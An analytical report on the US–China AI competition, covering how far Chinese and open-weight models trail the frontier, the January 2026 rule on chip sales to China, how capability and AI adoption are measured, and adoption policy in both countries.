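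Chhabra thinks that the American lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese laboratories could not distil American models. He works for a company that wants the government to act against distillation, so his estimate is not conclusive, but it suggests that policy could lengthen the lead. Even 18 months is short compared with the time that hospitals, factories and armies usually take to reorganise around a new technology. If they have barely begun when the lead ends, the country will have gained little money or military power from it. Being first matters most where a few people can use a new model immediately and the effects last, as in cyber operations and perhaps AI research itself.

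### Policies that protect a lead

A government that puts the frontier first will try to limit its rival's computing power. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's paper *2028* also calls on Washington to act against chip smuggling and China's use of chips in foreign data centres.

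Another policy is to protect model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for certain weights, but BIS abolished it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Protecting weights now depends more on developers' own security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wants stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

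Developers or governments can also limit who may use the newest models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and since September 2025 it has refused service to companies majority-owned from China or other restricted countries, wherever those companies are located. These limits help preserve a security advantage, but they conflict with the hope that the best model will win users everywhere, because a foreign bank that can't buy the leading model may well choose a Chinese one.

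Amodei suggested in an interview with ChinaTalk that a country with a two-year lead might use six months of it to make its systems safe. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for slower AI progress, while insisting that the United States need not give up its lead. China's *Global Times* newspaper dismissed the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

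US chip policy has not consistently prioritized the frontier. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25% of sales. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which remained off-limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

BIS put the change into effect on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would deny licences for such exports. They now review applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the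 chip exchanges data with its memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

The rule also caps the total TPP of each product shipped to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 400,000 to China and Macau. Shipments are counted from the product's commercial launch, so a chip that has sold well for years starts with a large allowance. Each product has its own cap, so sales of the MI325X would not use up any of the H200's allowance.

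Exporters must meet several other conditions:

- They must show that the sales will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

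Supporters and critics of chip sales to China disagree about how the sales would affect both the frontier and diffusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends them partly because he wants AI systems around the world to run on American technology. Anthropic fears they could instead help Chinese hardware spread. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, American chips help to meet demand in China, which lets China export its own older chips. The cap may matter less than Beijing's policy. In January, Chinese officials reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

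The January policy appears to remain in force in early December 2026. BIS issued a broader rule in November that restricts remote access to chips and sales to five more countries, but Morrison Foerster does not list the H200 policy among the changes. Officials also seem to be using the policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

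## How are frontier capability and diffusion measured?

Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months. Other estimates from 2026 range from about three to eight months, largely because researchers tested different models on different tasks and used different rules to convert scores into months. Diffusion is harder to observe because nobody keeps a record of everyone who uses AI. Microsoft estimates it for most countries from activity on its own platforms, but this works less well for China than for the United States.

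### Combining many tests into one score

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of marking the answers. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The two looked almost equal on one set of competition mathematics problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek 96%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

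The research organisation Epoch AI combines easy and hard tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so Epoch uses item response theory, a technique examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. For example, if models A and B were both tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, Epoch can use B's two results to estimate how much harder the second benchmark is, and then compare A with C.

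Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that links a model's capability to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. Models with capabilities of 140 and 150 have expected scores of 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI, but 39% and 59% on WeirdML.

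Epoch estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from models' actual scores. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, because a near-perfect or near-zero score is weak evidence of how good the model is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

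That does not make Fable 5.2 16% more capable than GPT-5. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary, and so is the zero on Epoch's scale. A difference in points has no fixed practical meaning either. If a model scores 50% on a benchmark, Epoch's equation predicts that a model 8 points higher on Epoch's scale will score about 84% if the benchmark is ARC-AGI, but only 65% if it is WeirdML.

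A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and mostly they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. For benchmarks from different fields, the figure was 0.68. However, Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very good in its own field. Some tests are also faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Epoch's latest benchmark reviews had verified one benchmark and found three flawed, but lacked enough information to judge another four.

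### Turning points into months

Analysts can express the gap between two countries' models in points or in time. The gap in time is how long ago the leading country's models were as capable as the follower's are now. Epoch AI used the same method to compare open-weight models with the leading models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. The average gap was four months, or 8 points.

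Epoch's four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models because it requires only that the older leader be "not significantly better." Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an index value of 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has 153.5. Their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (148 to 159 for Kimi, 151 to 161 for Gemini), so Epoch's rule could well count Kimi as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

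*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and a rule close to Epoch's stricter one. It put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score that much earlier.

The gap had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Under Raschka's rule, the gap grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is shortest just after a release. An average over five months, such as Epoch's, also includes the long waits between releases. This is one reason to expect a longer gap from Epoch than from Raschka, even if the competition had not changed between May and December.

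### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests can affect the measured gap more than the rule for counting months. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The estimated gap therefore differed by six months depending on the tests used.

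DeepSeek did worst in CAISI's evaluation on PortBench, on the abstract-reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 79% for GPT-5.5) and on a set of hacking challenges (32% against 71%). CAISI gives equal weight to each of five fields, and two of these tests are each the only one in their field, so the three carry about half the weight of the nine tests that DeepSeek took. A bank choosing a model to summarise letters would weight the tests differently. CAISI also has a stake in the results, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on China. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores.

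Another likely reason is that CAISI used some tasks that developers could not have seen. Developers can practise on public benchmarks, and the answers may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models are four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch also acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that its four-month estimate may therefore be too short. The difference between public and private results is about as large as the difference between Epoch's and CAISI's estimates in spring 2026.

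Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days behind at launch. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed six months, partly because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical work. His estimate is one commentator's judgement, made before many people had tried the model, but it is consistent with the private tests.

Cybersecurity needs its own measurement because Epoch's general index contains almost no cyber tests, and a short lead may matter most in this domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index and finds that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports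 a slightly shorter gap of four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the older GLM-5.2. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

To estimate how far China's open-weight models are behind, the browser maker Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task a model can complete half the time, rather than benchmark percentages. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* says Mozilla's report put the gap at 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

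| Estimate | Date | Chinese or open-weight models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4.4 |
| AISI, cyber | 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
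| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |

Most of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind, is American and open-weight, and some Chinese models are closed. But in Epoch's data from the spring, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, so the best open-weight model is a reasonable stand-in for the best Chinese one.

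Together, the estimates suggest that the best Chinese models are three or four months behind on familiar tests, and perhaps six to eight on cyber work and tasks their developers have not seen. CAISI's eight-month estimate may overstate the gap in December, because Moonshot has since released a stronger model. But all these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so they may understate the American laboratories' lead.

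Estimates differ on whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch's average gap rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, whereas AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities fell. *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but Raschka estimates that R1 was 130 days behind at launch, further behind than Kimi K3.

A gap in months also doesn't show whether the follower is good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, despite being six or seven months behind, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

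Not everyone who downloads a model gets the performance measured in tests. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 requires at least 64 AI chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics card was 23 points below. A hospital that keeps patients' notes on its own machines will therefore be further behind than the headline figures suggest, unless it can afford the hardware to run larger models.

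### Counting the people who use AI

Microsoft's measure of diffusion, the AI user share, is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from its own platforms and scales it up to the working-age population. According to the news site CoinGeek, Microsoft adjusts for the market shares of different devices and operating systems. It also adjusts for internet access, since people who are offline can't use a hosted model.

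A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Imagine a country with 10 million people aged 15 to 64.

1. Microsoft's data covers 2 million people who use Windows computers. Of these, 600,000 used an AI website or app during the quarter, which is 30%.
2. Another 4 million people go online only with phones or other computers. If 30% of them also used AI, that adds 1.2 million users.
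3. The remaining 4 million people have no internet access, so they add nobody.
4. The total is 1.8 million users. Divided by 10 million, this gives an AI user share of 18%.

The second step matters most because it concerns twice as many people as Microsoft can observe. With the same Windows data, the country's true share would be 24% if 45% of the phone users had used AI, but 12% if only 15% had.

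Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the worldwide rate of AI use rose from 16.3% in the second half of 2025 to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The later period was half as long, so occasional users had less time to be counted, and the real growth may have been somewhat faster. The worldwide rate reached 18.8% in the second quarter. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 73.3%, and the United States ranked 21st at 33.0%.

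The American ranking is good evidence that building the best models does not guarantee their wide use at home. But model quality still seems to matter. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) partly attributes faster adoption in Asia, where South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains, to better performance in Asian languages. Income and internet access matter too. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used AI in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South".

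National shares also don't show how many users each country has. China has more than four times as many working-age people as the United States, so it could have a much lower user share and still have more users. The total matters to a company that wants customers or feedback on its products, but the share is more relevant to Ding's argument about productivity.

### Why the Chinese figure is less certain

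Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes its estimate for China less reliable. Windows computers don't record the AI use of people who only use a Chinese chatbot on a phone, or of office workers whose computers run a Chinese operating system. Microsoft has to infer their AI use from the behaviour of others.

The error could go in either direction. If AI has spread mainly through phone apps, Windows data will understate its use. If Windows users are more likely than others to live in cities and work in offices, they may use AI more than the average person, and scaling up from them will overstate national use. Microsoft's adjustment for device market share corrects for how many people use each kind of device, but it can't by itself show how much they use AI on devices Microsoft doesn't observe. A difference of a few percentage points between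 China and another country therefore means little, although a very large difference would probably still appear in better data.

### What these measures leave out

A user count gives the same weight to a person who tried a chatbot once in three months and one who works with it all day. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, which could happen without any new users. The count may also miss AI inside other software. For example, a doctor who reads an AI-generated summary in the hospital's record system may never open a website or app that Microsoft recognises as an AI product.

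Neither a user count nor a capability score measures productivity. An employee can use AI every day for work of little value, and a model can score well on benchmarks without being able to do a whole job. Epoch tested whether six models could replace its staff by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the models could not yet do so. To find an effect on productivity, researchers would have to compare what firms produce before and after they adopt AI. Surveys of firms come closer to measuring this effect than Microsoft's data does, because they at least cover use at work.

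Capability scores also don't measure price. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A foreign company choosing between the two may care more about price than about how far either trails the frontier.

Both kinds of measure also omit dependence on a supplier. Two countries could each have a user share of 40%, but one might run open-weight models in its own data centres while the other relies on a single American or Chinese cloud company. Figures for tokens (the pieces of text that models process), downloads and market share can show whose models people choose. Judging dependence also requires knowing who hosts the models, what the contracts allow and how quickly customers could switch.

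| Instrument | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Which released models do best across many benchmarks? | Price, most cyber skills, unreleased models |
| Months behind | How long ago did the leaders perform as well as the follower does now? | Whether the follower is good enough for a given job |
| CAISI's comparisons | How do Chinese and American models compare when some of the tests are not public? | Fields outside its five, models it has not tested |
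| Cyber evaluations by Epoch and AISI | How far behind are open-weight models at cyber tasks? | Ability in other fields |
| Microsoft's AI user share | What share of working-age people used generative AI in a given period? | Frequency of use, choice of supplier, effect on output |
| Surveys of firms | How many businesses report using AI, and for what? | Use outside work, whether the AI improves results |
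| Token, download and market-share figures | Whose models do developers and customers choose? | How easily they could switch |

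## How far has AI spread inside the American and Chinese economies?

About a fifth of American businesses use AI, according to the US Census Bureau. China's official figure is over 30%, but it covers only larger manufacturers. The two figures come from different questions put to different kinds of firms, so they don't show which country is ahead. China has many more AI users and far more industrial robots than the United States, but it is much less certain that its ordinary firms use AI more than American ones do.

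### American firms

The Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that until October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no. Since November 2025 the Bureau has asked about AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

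About 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025, based on the old survey question. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, based on the new one. Some of this increase was real growth, but the new wording probably explains much of it.

Growth since then has been slow. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption at 17% to 20% between mid-December and early May, although firms had told the Bureau in the winter that they expected to reach 22% within six months. By August, the rate was roughly one-fifth among the smallest firms and more than one-third among the largest, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

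The rate rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. This does not mean that 32% of workers use AI, since a company with 10,000 staff counts in full even if only its marketing department uses it. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% use AI. Most adopters still use it narrowly, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions.

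Other surveys find much higher rates. In a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, 78% of US firms used AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, the same months in which the Census Bureau found 18%. The researchers counted several technologies, including machine learning for processing data, and probably reached fewer very small firms.

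In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the payments company Ramp uses business spending data to estimate the adoption rate at 46.6%. Spending data misses firms that use only free tools, and Ramp's customers may be more willing than average to buy software. The St. Louis Fed attributes the differences between American surveys mostly to how they measure adoption. The Census survey is the best guide to ordinary businesses because its sample represents all businesses, including the many small ones.

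These rates don't measure how much firms gain from AI. In the NBER survey, 89% of firms across the four countries reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average. These results fit the long delay that Ding expects, but they would also fit if AI had little to offer most firms. The answers cover 2023 to 2025, so they leave out the stronger models of 2026.

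### Chinese users and firms

China's most widely quoted figures are for individual users. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys the country's internet use, reported 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 in its 57th statistical report, *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). That was 42.8% of the population, up from 17.7% a year earlier. By the end of June 2026, the total had passed 700 million and the share 50%, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), describes the newer total as an estimate.

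CNNIC's 2025 figure includes anyone who had used generative AI at least once in six months. QuestMobile, a commercial data firm, uses a stricter one-month window. It found that 499 million people used Chinese AI apps in May 2026, up 85% from a year earlier (TechNode, 2026). That is roughly 35% of the population, and it leaves out assistants built into phones. The average user spent 183 minutes a month on the apps, or about six minutes a day.

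The share of people using generative AI has risen very quickly in China, but it may be just as high in the United States. Microsoft's estimate for the United States, 31.3% of working-age people in the first quarter of 2026, is well below CNNIC's figure for China, but the two aren't directly comparable because Microsoft uses device data and CNNIC surveys people. In the Real-Time Population Survey in August 2025, about 55% of American adults under 65 said they used generative AI.

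The Chinese total is also a poor guide to use in industry, because students make up 30.1% of the users in CNNIC's December survey and factory workers only 1.3%. About a third of users prepare work summaries, meeting minutes or presentations with AI, and 10.8% write code with it.

Two figures describe Chinese industry more directly, but they are hard to reconcile. CNNIC cites a survey by the market research firm IDC in which the share of industrial firms using large models or AI agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (郑, 2026) describes a later CNNIC report, in which just over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI technology in June 2026. The second figure should be higher, because it is more recent and large models are only one kind of AI. IDC may have surveyed firms that were more digital than average. The lower figure is safer to use because it refers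 to a defined group, manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan.

That group is still a small part of Chinese business. CNNIC counts 64.7 million small and medium-sized enterprises in China. Nearly three-quarters of them are "micro" enterprises, and fewer than a tenth are in manufacturing. The Census Bureau's figure, by contrast, includes small American shops and restaurants.

| Source | Which firms | What counts as use | Share using AI |
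|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function | 17–20% (December 2025–May 2026) |
| US Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same | The same | 32% (November 2025–January 2026) |
| NBER | US firms whose executives responded | Any of several AI technologies | 78% (November 2025–January 2026) |
| CNNIC | Larger Chinese manufacturers | AI technology | Over 30% (June 2026) |
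| IDC | Chinese industrial firms | Large models or agents | 47.5% (2025) |

The closest match is between the largest American employers, more than a third of which use AI, and China's larger manufacturers, of which just over 30% do. But the American group includes banks and software companies, which use AI more than most. A fair comparison would need the same survey in both countries. The NBER survey covered the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, but not China.

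### Factories and public offices

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in American ones. Many of these machines repeat a fixed movement and use little or no AI, so the numbers measure automation more than the spread of AI. But they suggest that Chinese manufacturers are willing to invest in new equipment, and AI may be easier to add in factories that already have robots and sensors.

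Humanoid robots depend more on AI, but few are at work yet. Chan told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 in 2025, while car makers such as Xiaomi and NIO were still experimenting with them on assembly lines. CNNIC expects Chinese output to pass 100,000 in 2026. Chan also said that American firms are strong in the software, and that many people regard Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving technology.

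Chinese industry uses AI more in office work than on production lines. Of the industrial uses of large models that CNNIC lists, 33% are in research and design, 32% in management and 24% in production. CNNIC also reports that China's "lead factories" use AI in more than 70% of their business activities, but the government chose these factories as examples for others to follow.

Chinese public bodies have adopted AI quickly since DeepSeek and other open-weight models became available. CNNIC describes AI "digital employees" in Shenzhen that handle 240 kinds of task and have cut the time for reviewing official documents by 90%. It also reports that chatbots now answer nearly a third of the public-service enquiries that staff used to handle. The government makes these claims about its own projects, and CNNIC doesn't say how many offices have had similar results.

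The American evidence is older, but it comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2025 the office examined the AI inventories of 11 agencies, which listed 1,110 uses in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. A pilot project counts the same in these inventories as a system that thousands of staff use, so the totals can't show whether American agencies are behind Chinese ones.

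### What AI Plus asks for

China has a national programme for AI adoption called "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued opinions on the initiative that cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the government wants "broad and deep integration" of AI with all six by 2027. It also wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by then, with a target of 90% for 2030. By 2035 China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

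The passage setting these targets does not specify what the percentages are a share of. The Chinese original uses the same word, *pujilü* (普及率), for both years. CNNIC uses that word for both the share of people who have used generative AI and the share of manufacturers that use AI, so official usage doesn't settle the question. The newsletter Geopolitechs takes the target to mean that over 70% of people in China will use AI products every day, while Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in a state newspaper, reads it as more than 70% adoption across the six fields.

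How close China is to its target depends heavily on what the target measures. The share of people using generative AI rose from 36.5% in June 2025 to just over 50% a year later, and at that pace it would reach about 70% by the end of 2027. If the target covers larger manufacturers, the share of them using AI would have to more than double in 18 months to meet it. If it refers to devices, China could get most of the way there as people replace their phones, without any change in how firms work. CNNIC's surveys are the closest thing to a progress report, but they are not an audit and don't measure agent use separately.

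Ministries have followed with plans for particular sectors. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes a plan to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" for other firms to learn from. Another plan aims to make AI-assisted diagnosis widely available in local clinics by 2027.

The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues this policy. According to Chan, it makes "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines) a major priority, and a new $138 billion national venture capital fund will also invest in embodied AI. Related plans extend the policy to other sectors and to cities. The national agriculture plan, issued in June 2026, includes AI use among its main goals.

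Chongqing's AI plan for 2026–2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90% target for 2030. The city's earlier action plan set a faster schedule than Beijing's, with 70% by 2026 and 80% by 2027. Local officials who compete to meet a loosely defined target early have a reason to choose the definition that gives the highest number.

### American policy on adoption

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for faster adoption, but it sets no national percentage target. It attributes slow adoption, especially in fields such as health care, partly to distrust, unclear rules and a lack of standards. Its proposals include "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can test AI under relaxed rules, and an effort led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for individual sectors. It also tells federal agencies to give staff access to advanced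 language models if their work would benefit.

The U.S. government has moved fastest on purchasing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged for OpenAI to offer them ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. The same month, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend existing job-training grants on AI skills. Neither step needed much new money. Even at $1, agencies still have to train their staff and decide which records ChatGPT may access, and the price may rise once they depend on it.

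The US government has mostly left AI adoption by private firms to the market. Companies therefore have little reason to buy AI just to please officials, so American adoption figures may reflect real demand better than Chinese ones. But cheap software for federal agencies does little to help small manufacturers that don't know where to start with AI.

### Does China still have an implementation gap?

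In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding supports his claim of a diffusion deficit with a 2020 report that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese enterprises had begun projects to improve their business with data-based predictions. He also cites a Chinese technology outlet, which reported that companies weren't using large models in 2023 because the models performed poorly on specialised industrial tasks, were expensive to adapt, and were hard for buyers to compare.

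Ding also cites government control as an explanation. Chinese rules on storing data locally made foreign cloud services harder to use, and large state-owned companies hesitated to put their data in anyone else's data centre. Censorship is also hard to reconcile with models that can write about any subject. In April 2023 the government proposed rules requiring developers to verify their training data, but it later relaxed some of them.

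Some recent evidence supports Ding. Most larger Chinese manufacturers still don't use AI, even by the official count. When the government launched AI Plus, its planning agency acknowledged that supply and demand were poorly matched and that there was a "last mile" problem in getting AI into use, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. CNNIC reports a shortage of more than 5 million skilled AI workers, but that may repeat an old estimate, since Ding had already quoted a Chinese ministry's figure of 5 million.

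Other evidence suggests that the barriers have weakened. Chinese regulators approved 446 new generative AI services in 2025, 87% more than in 2024, so licensing has not stopped companies from launching products. Open-weight models may also have reduced the problem with cloud services, since a state-owned company can run DeepSeek on its own machines. Ding's cloud figures would then be a less reliable guide to AI adoption than when he collected them. Chan adds that both Chinese firms and officials concentrate on adopting AI and building it into physical products, where the country's manufacturing base helps.

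The two sides are partly describing different things. Those who say AI is spreading quickly in China can point to hundreds of millions of app users, robots in factories and projects in public offices. Ding is interested in whether ordinary firms across the economy become more productive, which none of this evidence measures. He already treated mobile payments as a consumer success that didn't carry over to business, and chatbots could turn out the same way.

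The evidence no longer supports a confident claim that China is far behind the United States in using AI, but it doesn't show that China has overtaken it either. The United States also has a gap between building AI and using it. Its companies build the best models, but about four-fifths of its businesses reported no use of AI in the spring. Small firms are probably the biggest weakness in both countries, and Chinese official statistics reveal the least about them.

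### Which policies could speed up adoption?

Ding's main advice is to train many more people who can apply AI, including at community colleges, instead of concentrating on elite researchers. China is already moving this way. CNNIC reports that 38.1% of students in higher education take a degree or some courses related to AI, and the government has published an *"AI + Education" Action Plan*. Ding's book presents a link across countries between software training and computer use. This is the best evidence for the policy, but it concerns an earlier technology. Enrolment figures also don't measure how much students learn. Ding cites a Chinese white paper which found that many universities lacked the computing power and data to give students practical experience.

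Small firms may need advice as much as trained recruits. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 American business owners who had been through its small-business programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Although 86% used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 77% said more training and resources would help. The rate of use is about four times what the Census Bureau finds among the smallest firms, but this doesn't show that the programme raised it. Owners who seek out such a programme are probably more ambitious to begin with, and the two surveys asked different questions.

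Ding also recommends centres and field services that help small firms apply new technology. Some evidence from before the AI boom supports this. In 1999 Ron Jarmin, a Census Bureau economist, compared American manufacturers that had used government-backed advice centres with those that had not. From 1987 to 1992, labour productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more at the centres' clients. He adjusted for differences between the plants, though better-run ones may still have been more likely to ask for help. Advice on AI could plausibly have a similar effect, since small firms often find it harder to change how they work than to pay for a subscription.

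Public procurement can give suppliers their first large customer and show other organisations that a product works. Shenzhen's reported time savings are encouraging, but without a comparison with similar offices that didn't use AI, nobody can tell how much came from the software and how much from any paperwork changes made when it was installed.

Shared computing mainly helps researchers. Chan argues that American universities can't match companies' computing power and that federal support, such as the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, is too fragmented. A larger programme could train students on realistic systems and so help adoption later, but it would do little for a dentist or a small factory, which can already rent a model for a few dollars a month.

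Ding's Chinese source reported in 2023 that companies couldn't compare the AI models on offer, a problem that common standards address. An agreed test for AI that reads medical scans, for instance, would save each hospital from designing its own. China issued more than 40 national and industry AI standards in 2025, according to CNNIC, but that count doesn't show whether buyers use them. Standards can also slow adoption if officials set them too early, because a test written for chatbots may be useless for choosing an AI agent.

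## What power does control of cloud hosting give?

A government that can give orders to a cloud company gains some of the company's power over customers in other countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the general theory, which describes the world economy as a set of networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out of the network (the "chokepoint effect") and collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). To use either effect, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub, as well as laws and agencies at home that can make the hub's owner obey.

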